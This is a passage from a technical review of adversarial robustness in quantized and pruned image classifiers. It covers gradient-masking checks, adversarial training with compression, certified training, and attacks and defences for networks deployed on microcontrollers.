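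The last layer may explain the disagreement. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, while Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, which allows the network to keep its output scores moderate. Gupta and Ajanthan likewise found no masking in ImageNet networks with full-precision first and last layers and extra scaling factors. They tested only binary networks, so their results do not show how common masking is at 2 to 8 bits.

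### Tests to apply to a table of results

Readers can often spot masking from the published numbers, starting with accuracy under transfer and white-box attacks. If accuracy is lower under transfer, the white-box attack has failed. Higher accuracy under transfer is weaker evidence against masking, because the transferred examples may be poorly suited to the target. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* predicts that transfer attacks will work especially well on heavily quantized networks, but Bernhard and colleagues measured poor transfer between precisions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends using a substitute as similar to the target as possible.

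*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) applied this test to 8-bit networks that identify imagined movements from brain signals. After post-training quantization, one network had 22.57% accuracy under direct PGD and 22.78% on adversarial examples generated on its full-precision version. The full-precision version had 22.83% accuracy under direct PGD. Quantizing this network to 8 bits therefore neither hid its gradients nor made it more robust.

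PGD takes many steps, so it should also do more damage than FGSM, which takes one. On the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, accuracy is only slightly lower under PGD (78.01%) than under FGSM (79.92%). The full-precision version falls from 11.01% under FGSM to 0.04% under PGD, so the binary network's small gap is a warning sign of gradient masking. The binary ResNet-18 shows a much larger gap than the binary VGG-16, from 40.84% to 8.57%, but its true robust accuracy is close to zero, so this comparison can miss partial masking.

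If adding still more steps barely changes accuracy, the attack may have converged or it may be stuck, and only a different attack can show which. Rehman and Shafique got the same accuracy with 10, 20 and 50 steps in a pilot test and took this as a sign that the attack had converged. Gupta and Ajanthan also saw little change with more steps, but their attack was stuck.

Gradient-free attacks are a natural choice because masked gradients don't affect them. On the fully binarized CIFAR-10 network of Bernhard and colleagues, the gradient-free attack SPSA reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with 66% under BIM. But rounding can make these attacks fail too. ZOO estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, which either has no effect on rounded activations or makes them jump. It left a 2-bit network with 83% accuracy, while CW with the straight-through estimator left it with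 6%. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, left Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations at 21.45%, making it less effective than even the masked PGD attack.

Any defence should fail at very large perturbation budgets. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined SABRE, a defence that processes images before classification. Its designers had reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of half the pixel range, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. The same reasoning applies to attacks that set no limit on perturbation size, such as CW. In Oendro, de Jong and Maji (2021), *Stochastic-Shield*, an undefended 8-bit VGG-16 kept 66.7% accuracy under CW, probably because the attack was weak.

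This test did not detect the masking in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks, whose accuracy fell normally as the budget grew. They attribute this to PGD's random starting point. A larger budget allows a noisier start, and the noise can cause mistakes even if the gradient is useless.

Finally, a paper on quantized networks should state how its attack computes gradients through rounding. One version of SABRE's code rounded its inputs to eight levels and had no rule for differentiating that step, so PGD received a gradient of zero and accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. Carlini removed the rounding only during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0%.

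An attack's gradient rule can be wrong even when it is stated. SABRE's first version treated its processing step as the identity when computing gradients, as the straight-through estimator does with rounding, although the step already had a usable gradient. A later version replaced rounding with a smooth function whose slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so the attack moved away from adversarial examples. A good rule for rounding also does not help when the gradient vanishes in the softmax.

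A defence can pass every usual check and still depend on masking. The noise defence that Popovic and colleagues broke showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, who cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Only averaging over the noise revealed the masking. Oendro and colleagues do not describe such averaging, although their defence switches off random parts of the network at each run.

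Researchers have tried to make these checks more systematic. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that examine the attack's progress instead of its final score. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes numerical measures of masking, on the grounds that a checklist reveals little about the loss surface. A simpler precaution when reading a published table is to treat the lowest accuracy under any attack at the stated budget as an upper limit on robustness. The true figure may be lower, because different attacks often succeed on different images.

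## Experiments that combine adversarial training with quantization or pruning

Most comparisons so far set a compressed defence against a full-precision adversarially trained network. An engineer could also compress the adversarially trained network itself. If the compressed network keeps its robustness, a new compression defence has to beat it at the same size to be worth using.

### Robust weights before and after quantization

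Li and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They started from PGD-trained, normally trained or random weights, and quantized weights and activations to the same number of bits. Their post-training quantization (PTQ) method places quantization levels more densely where values are common, and their quantization-aware training (QAT) method learns where to clip the activations. They ran QAT on clean images or on PGD examples, for 60 epochs from trained weights and 200 from random ones.

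Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in percent. The 32-bit column has no rounding, so QAT there is further training.

| Starting weights | Method | 32 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PTQ | 92.15 / 0.00 | 91.98 / 0.00 | 91.84 / 0.00 | 87.91 / 0.02 |
| PGD-trained | PTQ | 77.06 / 46.43 | 76.95 / 46.58 | 76.95 / 47.74 | 76.16 / 47.84 |
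| PGD-trained | QAT, clean images | 90.93 / 0.00 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 88.95 / 0.10 |
| PGD-trained | QAT, PGD examples | 77.46 / 46.34 | 77.41 / 47.36 | 77.62 / 47.57 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
| Ordinary | QAT, PGD examples | 70.65 / 41.25 | 67.23 / 36.89 | 67.51 / 37.14 | 64.95 / 50.29 |
| Random | QAT, PGD examples | 76.30 / 46.83 | 74.41 / 46.79 | 74.04 / 46.48 | 72.17 / 45.83 |

A PGD-trained network keeps its robustness under post-training quantization to 4 bits, but loses it under ordinary quantization-aware training. The cause is the 60 epochs of fine-tuning on clean images rather than the rounding, because robustness also falls to zero at 32 bits. Clean accuracy rises by 12 points, so measuring it alone would not reveal the loss of robustness.

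Quantization-aware training (QAT) on PGD examples preserves robustness but requires seven extra passes per batch. At 4 bits, it improves on post-training quantization by only 0.02 points of clean accuracy and 0.64 points of robust accuracy, which hardly justifies the extra computation for this network. It did not help at 2 bits either, where only ordinary QAT from random weights converged, and the resulting network had no robustness.

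Li and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, training the quantized network to imitate a PGD-trained teacher without generating any adversarial examples. Starting from PGD-trained weights, the network reached 45.10% robust accuracy at 4 bits and 48.50% at 6 bits. With only 1% of the training images, it reached 43.42% and 47.93%. A 4-bit network that started from ordinary weights reached 19.40%, so most of the robustness came from the starting weights rather than the imitation.

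### How much the small differences can bear

Li and colleagues write that robustness after PTQ decreases with fewer bits, but their table shows it rising from 46.43% at 32 bits to 47.84% at 4. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point from sampling alone, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The attack on the 4-bit model also relies on approximate gradients through the rounding, so it may miss more adversarial examples than the attack on the 32-bit model. The results therefore contradict the claimed decrease but don't establish that robustness increases.

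The 50.29% in the fifth row is harder to explain. It is the highest robust accuracy in the table and 13 points above the 6-bit result, yet it comes from the network with the lowest clean accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that fewer bits increase robustness in this setting, but that conclusion depends entirely on this one result. At the other three widths, the full-precision network is the most robust. They tested these networks only with PGD, so the outlier could be due to an unusual training run or a failed attack.

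### Why studies disagree about bit width

Without adversarial training, quantizing a network to fewer bits improves robustness mainly against very small perturbations. Li and colleagues found that reducing activations from full precision to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 33.47 points at a perturbation size of 1/255, while reducing weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.31 points. The benefit disappeared at 8/255, probably because perturbations of that size push many activations across a rounding threshold.

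The RobustMQ benchmark shows the same pattern on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues used three QAT methods on four architectures, without adversarial training. The table gives their ResNet-18 results for one of these methods, DoReFa. An image counts in the last column only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack at the smallest budgets. These attacks include AutoAttack and versions of PGD that use different distance measures.

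| Bits | Clean (%) | PGD, 0.5/255 (%) | All attacks, smallest budgets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.31 | 26.61 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 70.60 | 19.39 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 71.51 | 13.03 | 1.49 |
| 32 | 71.06 | 13.96 | 1.30 |

The 2-bit network's lead over full precision shrank from 12.7 points under PGD to 4.3 under all the attacks together. At the medium and large budgets, accuracy was close to zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantization provides some defence, but their evidence comes from a budget one sixteenth of the usual 8/255. The 2-bit network was also less accurate on images with ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog, averaging 23.30% compared with 32.78% at full precision.

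Part of the disagreement comes from misreading. Li and colleagues cite RobustMQ and EMPIR as evidence that robustness falls with fewer bits, but both papers report that low-bit networks resist attacks better. They cite Defensive Quantization for the opposite view, although Lin and colleagues designed it to counter the harm from ordinary quantization. That harm appeared under FGSM, but the full-precision network already had almost no robustness to PGD, so quantization could reduce it little further.

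If a network starts from PGD-trained weights and is not then trained on clean images, bit width makes little difference between 4 and 32 bits. Reducing it to 1 bit does worsen performance, as Gupta and Ajanthan found with PGD-trained networks.

### Choosing the precision of each layer

At 3 bits, the result depends heavily on how the quantizer works. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, rounded the weights of a PGD-trained wide ResNet-32 and left its activations at full precision. Rounding to evenly spaced 3-bit levels cut the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 19.8%. In their MNIST experiments, adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy from rounding than ordinary ones did.

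To find better settings, they split the error in a layer's output into three parts. If rounding changes the weights W by ΔW and an attack changes the input x by Δx, the output before the activation function changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term comes from the attack, the second from rounding, and the third from both together. The third is usually small enough to ignore. The largest singular value of ΔW bounds the second term for an input of a given size, so it measures the damage from rounding without running any attacks.

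The algorithm starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until two conditions hold. The largest singular value of the rounded weights must be at most 110% of the original value, and the largest singular value of ΔW must be below 0.3, or below 1.5 if the original value is at least 3. Song and colleagues chose these limits by trial. The algorithm tries both evenly spaced levels and logarithmic levels, which are denser near zero, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error.

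| Weights | Clean (%) | White-box PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3 | 46.8 |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| Layer by layer | 81.8 | 48.6 |

The algorithm chose logarithmic levels throughout, with 4 bits for the first two layers and the last, 2 bits for nine others and 3 bits for the rest. Clean accuracy was 48 points higher than in the uniform logarithmic network, although only the first two layers and the last had gained a bit and nine layers had lost one. Almost all of the uniform network's accuracy loss must therefore have come from those three layers, which many quantization schemes already keep at higher precision.

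The layer-wise network's lead over full precision under white-box PGD probably does not reflect a real gain in robustness. Its accuracy fell from 36.8% to 34.7% under the stronger of two white-box FGSM attacks, and from 80.6% to 75.7% on PGD examples made without access to its weights. Song and colleagues do not state their perturbation budgets, so their figures cannot be compared with those of other studies.

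The uniform 3-bit network is more instructive for anyone building a baseline. A defence could easily beat its 17.7%, and the comparison would look fair because both networks had the same precision and the baseline was trained with PGD.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Compression can also come first. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, trained networks on clean images, compressed them, and then fine-tuned them on PGD examples for only three epochs. They compressed either with 8-bit PTQ or by pruning the convolutional filters with the smallest total weight. For comparison, they did the same to PGD-trained networks. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again as clean and robust accuracy in percent:

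| Compressed network | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | PGD fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8-bit | 88.23 / 0.09 | 90.75 / 0.01 | 84.21 / 60.03 |
| Ordinary, pruned | 86.68 / 0.00 | 89.74 / 0.00 | 81.98 / 56.99 |
| PGD-trained, 8-bit | 85.64 / 58.08 | 90.75 / 3.98 | 84.31 / 57.23 |
| PGD-trained, pruned | 74.95 / 35.31 | 89.31 / 3.26 | 83.18 / 57.13 |

The uncompressed PGD-trained network had 85.72% clean and 57.22% robust accuracy, so three epochs of PGD fine-tuning appear to work as well as full PGD training. The table also shows that fine-tuning on clean images removes robustness in pruned networks too. Pruning reduced accuracy much more than 8-bit rounding did, but PGD fine-tuning restored it.

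On CIFAR-10, full PGD training took 118 minutes, while fine-tuning took about 14 minutes on an uncompressed network and about 10 on a compressed one. Most of the saving therefore comes from running 3 epochs instead of 20. The fine-tuning times appear to exclude the ordinary training that came first. Based on pass counts, including it would add about 6 minutes, which still leaves a large saving.

The robust accuracies are harder to believe. The 8-bit network reached 60.03% after three epochs, well above the 52.48% of the best comparable ResNet-18 on RobustBench. The PGD test may have been too weak, or the attack may have run on rescaled pixel values, where a budget of 8/255 allows a smaller change to the original image.

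In their main experiments, Thorsteinsson and colleagues used a stronger test, the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. A fine-tuned 8-bit WideResNet-50 had 20.77% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its PGD-trained counterpart had 19.99%. These results are close, but PGD-trained networks in other studies typically have more than twice that accuracy. The baseline trained for only 20 epochs, and an appendix gives its robust accuracy as 15.89%. On CIFAR-100, the pruned and fine-tuned network had 11.88% robust accuracy and the baseline had 3.09%, which suggests that the baseline had barely learned to resist attacks. The experiments show that brief fine-tuning can match a short, weak run of PGD training, but not that it can match a good one.

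### Single-step training at low precision

Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, used FGSM-RS instead of PGD to train quantized versions of ResNet-56. They were mainly interested in multi-bit networks, which approximate each set of weights by a weighted sum of binary ones:

W ≈ α₁ sign(W₁) + α₂ sign(W₂) + … + α_M sign(W_M)

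The activations are represented the same way. Using several sets of binary values gives the network more capacity than a single set would, and the arithmetic still takes little compute. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| FGSM-RS-trained network | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 84.03 | 38.45 |
| 4-bit | 85.56 | 40.48 |
| 2-bit | 81.80 | 45.98 |
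| 1-bit | 75.64 | 44.15 |
| Multi-bit, three binary sets each | 81.65 | 52.02 |

The multi-bit network seems to gain 13.6 points over the full-precision one. Frickenstein and colleagues attribute the resilience of such networks to the gap between the sign function in the forward pass and its smooth substitute in the backward pass, which makes the attacker's gradients less accurate and so amounts to gradient masking. They argue that masking plays no part, since the straight-through estimator lets gradients through, but Gupta and Ajanthan broke binary networks that also let gradients through. Without a transfer or gradient-free attack, most of the gain could come from masking rather than real robustness. The pattern is inconsistent even under PGD-20, since on CIFAR-100 the 2-bit network was about a point less robust than the full-precision one.

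Frickenstein et al. did not train any of these networks with PGD. Li et al., Thorsteinsson et al. and Song et al. trained with PGD but not with FGSM. Lin et al. used both single-step and PGD training but added a Lipschitz penalty, and the Random Precision Switch paper used both with random bit widths. Neither shows how the two compare on an otherwise ordinary network at a fixed low precision.

It is therefore unclear whether FGSM-trained weights keep their robust accuracy after 4-bit PTQ as well as PGD-trained ones do. Testing this would take little computation, since PTQ needs no retraining. Running QAT with N-FGSM examples would take more, though they need only a quarter as many passes per batch as PGD-7. That experiment would show whether catastrophic overfitting occurs and whether the model reaches the 48% robust accuracy that Li and colleagues got with PGD.

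### Pruning adversarially trained networks

The usual way to prune a network is to remove its smallest weights. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *HYDRA* that a small weight may still matter for robustness, so they use the adversarial loss to choose which weights to remove. They give each weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score, and only the highest-scoring weights stay active. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower the loss on PGD examples while the weights stay fixed. They then remove the low-scoring weights and fine-tune the rest adversarially. The initial scores have to be proportional to the weights, because random initial scores gave poor results.

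Sehwag and colleagues tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 using 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255. The unpruned network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 74.7 / 45.6 |
| 95% | 78.9 / 48.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 71.5 / 42.3 |
| 99% | 73.2 / 41.7 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

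The last column matters for baselines because adversarial training works much better on a large network that is pruned afterwards than on a network that is sparse from the start. At 99% sparsity, the difference is 17 points of robust accuracy. Adversarial training of a sparse network from scratch is therefore a weak baseline for evaluating defences for very small networks.

The training method can affect robust accuracy more than pruning does. The unpruned VGG-16 had 44.2% robust accuracy with Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training, 7.7 points less than with the newer method used for the table. Removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA lowered robust accuracy by only 2.4 points.

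HYDRA removes individual weights, but ordinary hardware often cannot exploit the resulting sparsity. Removing whole neurons or filters, or replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank, gives more practical savings. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that the property that makes a network easy to compress in these ways also makes it easier to attack.

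A layer is easy to compress to low rank when a few of its singular values are much larger than the others. For example, a layer with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a layer with singular values 2, 0, 0 and 0 both have a Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) of 2. The second layer can be compressed to a single direction without loss, but it doubles any perturbation along that direction, while the first does not enlarge any perturbation.

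For a layer of width h, Barsbey and colleagues prove the bound

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value, k is the number of dominant ones, r is the share of the total that lies outside them, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are. For the two example layers, k is 4 and 1, and r and β are zero. The bound is then 1 for the first layer, which is exact, and 4 for the second, whose true value is 2. An upper bound like this only permits greater sensitivity and cannot prove that it occurs.

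Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with penalties that concentrate the weights in fewer filters, and robustness fell as compressibility rose. PGD training made the networks more robust overall, but the relative harm from compressibility stayed about the same. In a pruning test with PGD-trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the network trained to be compressible never matched the accuracy that the ordinary network had before pruning, on clean or attacked images. However, its accuracy held up considerably better than the ordinary network's as the share of pruned filters grew. Which network is better therefore depends on how much an engineer needs to prune.

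They got better results by allowing each layer the same relative error, instead of pruning the same share of every layer, and by penalizing large differences among the strongest filters. They also suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization. They cite recent benchmarks in which methods that build robustness into pruning, such as HYDRA, were only marginally better than pruning by weight magnitude.

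### Certified training for compressed networks

A stronger attack could lower any of these robust accuracies. Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of images for which a program has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer.

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a method that adapts certified training to compression. For pruning, CACTUS minimizes the average loss of the full network and pruned copies. For quantization, it trains against the most harmful small change to the weights it can find, as a stand-in for rounding. Xu and Singh compared it with SABR, a certified training method that ignores compression, using a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with input perturbations of up to 8/255.

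| Precision | SABR, clean / certified (%) | CACTUS, clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.27 / 32.65 |
| 16-bit floating point | 45.35 / 12.11 | 48.16 / 31.89 |
| 8-bit integer | 42.18 / 1.12 | 49.38 / 28.81 |

CACTUS keeps most of its certified accuracy at 8 bits, while SABR loses nearly all of it. But SABR's clean accuracy already drops by seven points at 16 bits, which normally has almost no effect, so the baseline may have been quantized incorrectly. The difference is much smaller with pruning. When 70% of the weights in each layer were removed, CACTUS had 32.46% certified accuracy and SABR had 31.73%.

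Obtaining the guarantee greatly lowers clean accuracy. The 8-bit CACTUS network correctly classifies only 49.38% of unaltered images, compared with 76.95% for Li and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-20 at the same precision.

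## Tests on microcontrollers and other deployment formats

Most of the quantized networks discussed so far only simulate quantization, rounding values to a few levels but still calculating in floating point. Microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips in sensors and appliances, run networks in integer arithmetic. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested attacks and defences on networks in the format used by TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for running neural networks on such chips.

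The tests used three small image networks. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, one detects whether a photograph contains a person, and one identifies diseases of coffee plants. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converted each trained network to 8-bit and 16-bit integers. The tests covered ten attacks and six defences. Four of the defences, including PGD training, change how the network is trained, and the other two process the image before it reaches the network.

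### Why the attacks start from the full-precision network

A white-box attack needs gradients, which the software on the device does not compute. The number format also makes gradients awkward to obtain, because the division of the 8 or 16 bits between whole numbers and fractions differs between layers and between a layer's inputs, outputs and weights. Costa and Pinto argue that anyone who wants a gradient must first convert all these values back to floating point, and is then attacking a different network. So they ran the gradient attacks on the full-precision original, rounded the resulting images to integers, and gave them to the integer networks. All their gradient-based results on integer networks therefore come from transfer attacks.

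Costa and Pinto also conclude that the straight-through estimator cannot work with this format, which is too strong a claim. The format prevents a gradient attack on the device itself, but an attacker who knows the scales and offsets can build a simulated copy that rounds in the same places and use the estimator on that. The white-box attacker they define has this information.

### PGD training compared with input preprocessing

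The table gives results for the 8-bit networks in percent. The AutoAttack budget was about 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on the coffee images. PGD training used ten steps and a budget of about 2/255.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Coffee, clean | Coffee, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 9.8 | 97.0 | 9.5 |
| PGD training | 81.8 | 73.2 | 96.0 | 76.9 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 8.2 | 97.4 | 10.4 |
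| Defensive distillation | 82.6 | 65.7 | 95.0 | 91.8 |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 14.4 |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9 | 55.2 | – | – |

PGD training remains effective at both attack budgets. Feature Squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, nearly matches it at the smaller budget but gives little protection at the larger one. Costa and Pinto explain that smoothing fails when an attack has also altered most of the neighbouring pixels.

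The settings may also have contributed. Those listed for the full-precision networks, which showed the same gap, are 4-bit colour on CIFAR-10 and 8-bit colour on the coffee images. With only 16 levels per colour, 4-bit colour is coarse enough to erase many changes of 1/255. The coffee images keep all 256 levels, so only the smoothing could help there. No dataset was tested with AutoAttack at both budgets, and even the larger budget is less than a third of the usual 8/255.

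The comparison also favours preprocessing. The PGD-trained networks were tested on adversarial examples built on their own full-precision versions, while Feature Squeezing and Pixel Defend were tested only on examples built on undefended networks. Costa and Pinto did not attack the preprocessing directly because it is known to mask gradients. But an attacker can adapt to gradient masking, as the re-attack on EMPIR showed, so the preprocessing results are probably too high.

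On the coffee images, PGD training held up better than defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities, against a version of the CW attack that limits the largest pixel change. Accuracy under this attack was 29.5% with PGD training and 5.0% with distillation. Distillation had looked better under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack had evidently missed many adversarial examples, since the CW perturbations on the distilled network were about as large as AutoAttack's.

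The study does not include an FGSM-trained network. Ensemble adversarial training, which takes its training examples from other networks, gave no more robustness than having no defence.

The person-detection results are harder to interpret. The PGD-trained 8-bit network scored 81.4% under AutoAttack but only 78.5% on clean images, which suggests that Costa and Pinto ran the attack on a different, easier sample of images than the clean test.

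### Rounding and gradient misalignment

Costa and Pinto offer two explanations for why some attacks transfer poorly to integer networks. The first is quantization shift, the threshold effect that Lin and colleagues had measured. Rounding erases small perturbations but can enlarge those that push a value to another quantization level.

Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation well. DeepFool changed values by about 0.37 brightness levels (root mean square). The 8-bit network kept 78.4% accuracy on these images, while the full-precision network had 6.6%. The CW attack mentioned above changed values by about 1.2 levels, and the 8-bit network had 5.6% accuracy. If the network's 256 input levels match the original pixel levels, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level before the first layer. Saving the image as an ordinary file would have the same effect.

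In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021) tested adversarial images on a real phone. The phone software provides no gradients, so they built the images on a larger computer and saved them as image files. One of their attacks, the Boundary Attack, starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original for as long as the network stays fooled. The resulting images are just across the decision boundary, and many no longer fooled the network once their pixel values were rounded for the file.

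Moving an unquantized network from the computer to the phone made little difference. Quantizing the networks lowered the Boundary Attack's success rate by a further 23.8 percentage points (median), but FGSM's by only 3.6 and BIM's by 2.4. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati recommend quantization as a low-overhead defence, but the only large gain was against the Boundary Attack, whose adversarial examples lie barely past the decision boundary.

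The second explanation is gradient misalignment, in which the gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks point in different directions. Costa and Pinto converted the integer networks back to floating point and compared their gradients with those of the originals. The cosine similarity was 0.99 for the coffee network but 0.00 for the other two.

The cosines of zero are hard to believe. They appear at 16 bits as well as 8, although the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of the original's and its accuracy under transferred PGD follows the same curve. AutoAttack examples also transferred almost perfectly to the 8-bit network, which had 9.8% accuracy on them, compared with 7.1% at full precision. Rehman and Shafique measured a cosine of at least 0.996 in simulated 8-bit networks for brain signals. A conversion error or vanished gradients could have produced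 the zeros.

### What a transfer attack can miss

Transferred examples can prove that an integer network is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image whenever the attack fails. It failed on most images for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, and the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.03, compared with about 0.22 if every image had been altered by the full budget. The 8-bit network therefore received mostly unaltered images, and its 73.2% largely reflects clean accuracy. The test omitted perturbations that failed at full precision, some of which might have fooled the 8-bit version. For the same reason, the 8-bit network's higher accuracy than its full-precision original (73.2% against 69.3%) is not evidence that quantization added robustness.

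Costa and Pinto also attacked the integer networks directly, using methods that need no gradients. With a budget of 3.8/255, Square Attack left the undefended 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 79.0%. The direct attack had failed on the undefended network, since Square Attack examples transferred from the full-precision network cut its accuracy to 29.9%. The lower accuracy of the PGD-trained network under direct attack is therefore not evidence that PGD training made it worse.

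*Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) argues that 8-bit networks seem robust partly because researchers have used unsuitable attacks. The paper assumes an attacker who can submit images and see only the predicted class. The attacker uses the network to label 50,000 images, trains a full-precision substitute on those labels, and runs PGD on the substitute. The paper estimates that collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.

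At a perturbation size of 8/255, the adversarial examples reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and its full-precision counterpart's from 84.8% to 40.2%. The attack therefore worked about equally well on both networks, although Huckelberry and colleagues describe it as specific to quantized hardware. The older direct attacks, by contrast, worked much better on the full-precision network than on the 8-bit one.

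The 40.2% accuracy under the transfer attack probably overestimates robustness by around 40 points, because white-box PGD at 8/255 normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. Huckelberry and colleagues did not attack any adversarially trained network, and Costa and Pinto used much smaller budgets for AutoAttack, so neither study shows how well a PGD-trained network on a microcontroller would withstand attacks at 8/255.

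### Simulated and native 8-bit networks

A better test is to attack a differentiable simulation and then run the resulting examples on the device. Rehman and Shafique did this with their brain-signal networks, which choose among four imagined movements. They trained each network on nine people's recordings with three random seeds. Their PGD attack took 20 steps with five restarts and a budget of ε = 0.005 in standardized signal units, which have no equivalent as a fraction of 255. These are the simulated results for EEGNet, the smaller of two designs:

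| Version of EEGNet | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39 | 22.83 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 25.96 | 24.01 |
| 8-bit, PTQ | 57.42 | 22.57 |
| 8-bit, QAT | 57.45 | 22.52 |

None of the versions that kept their clean accuracy gained meaningful robustness. The 70% pruned network has the highest accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on clean signals is already close to chance for four classes.

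Pruning made transfer attacks slightly weaker. Examples built on the full-precision network did 96.3% as much damage to the 50% pruned network as a direct attack did, compared with 99.4% for the PTQ network. A test using only transfer attacks would therefore have slightly overstated the pruned network's robustness, giving it about 24.9% accuracy instead of 23.6%.

For the native test, Rehman and Shafique exported the PTQ networks from one seed to a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. The device and the simulation made the same prediction for 97.4% of clean signals and 97.8% of attacked ones with EEGNet, and for about 95% of both with the second design. EEGNet's accuracy under PGD was 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on the device. Some layers ran in 32-bit floating point, so a fully integer version might match the simulation less closely.

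The results are good evidence that simulation can predict how a device responds to an attack. But the study has no adversarially trained baseline, so it does not test whether a PGD-trained model stays robust on the device.

It is also normal for two devices to disagree on a few percent of images. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 with identical scales on several processors, using only clean images. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 images, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. At full precision, every pair tested agreed on all 1,000. The differences arise when a layer's exact integer sums are rescaled and rounded back to 8 bits. Overall accuracy barely changed because the errors mostly cancelled out.

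A device can also run a different quantization from the one a researcher tested. One Qualcomm chip did not use the scales supplied with the network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message. Measuring clean accuracy on the device would catch a failure this large but could miss smaller changes.

### Training cost and inference cost

Adversarial training changes only the values of the weights, so a PGD-trained network needs the same memory, time and energy for each prediction as an ordinary network of the same size. The developer does the extra computation once, on a large computer, before deployment. Costa and Pinto prefer training-based defences on microcontrollers for this reason. *TinyML Security* (2024), a survey, calls these defences the most realistic option because preprocessing often needs more computation than such devices have available.

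Preprocessing adds computation to every prediction. Reducing the number of colours adds little, but Feature Squeezing's smoothing filter needs a chip with suitable signal-processing or floating-point hardware. Pixel Defend runs each image through a generative network with more than two million parameters, too many for the microcontrollers in the study.

Voting also takes more computation, since EMPIR runs three networks for each prediction. One of those networks is full-precision, so EMPIR can't run on the many small accelerators that support only quantized networks. Random Precision Switch runs one network per prediction, but it needs hardware that supports many bit widths, and TensorFlow Lite Micro offers only two bit widths.

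By a rough calculation, the extra compute for voting at inference soon exceeds the extra compute for adversarial training. Fifty epochs of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 add 50 × 50,000 × 10 = 25 million forward-backward passes, or 75 million forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. A vote among three networks that need equal compute adds two forward passes per prediction, so it exceeds the extra training compute after 37.5 million predictions. One camera processing 30 frames a second would make that many predictions in about two weeks.

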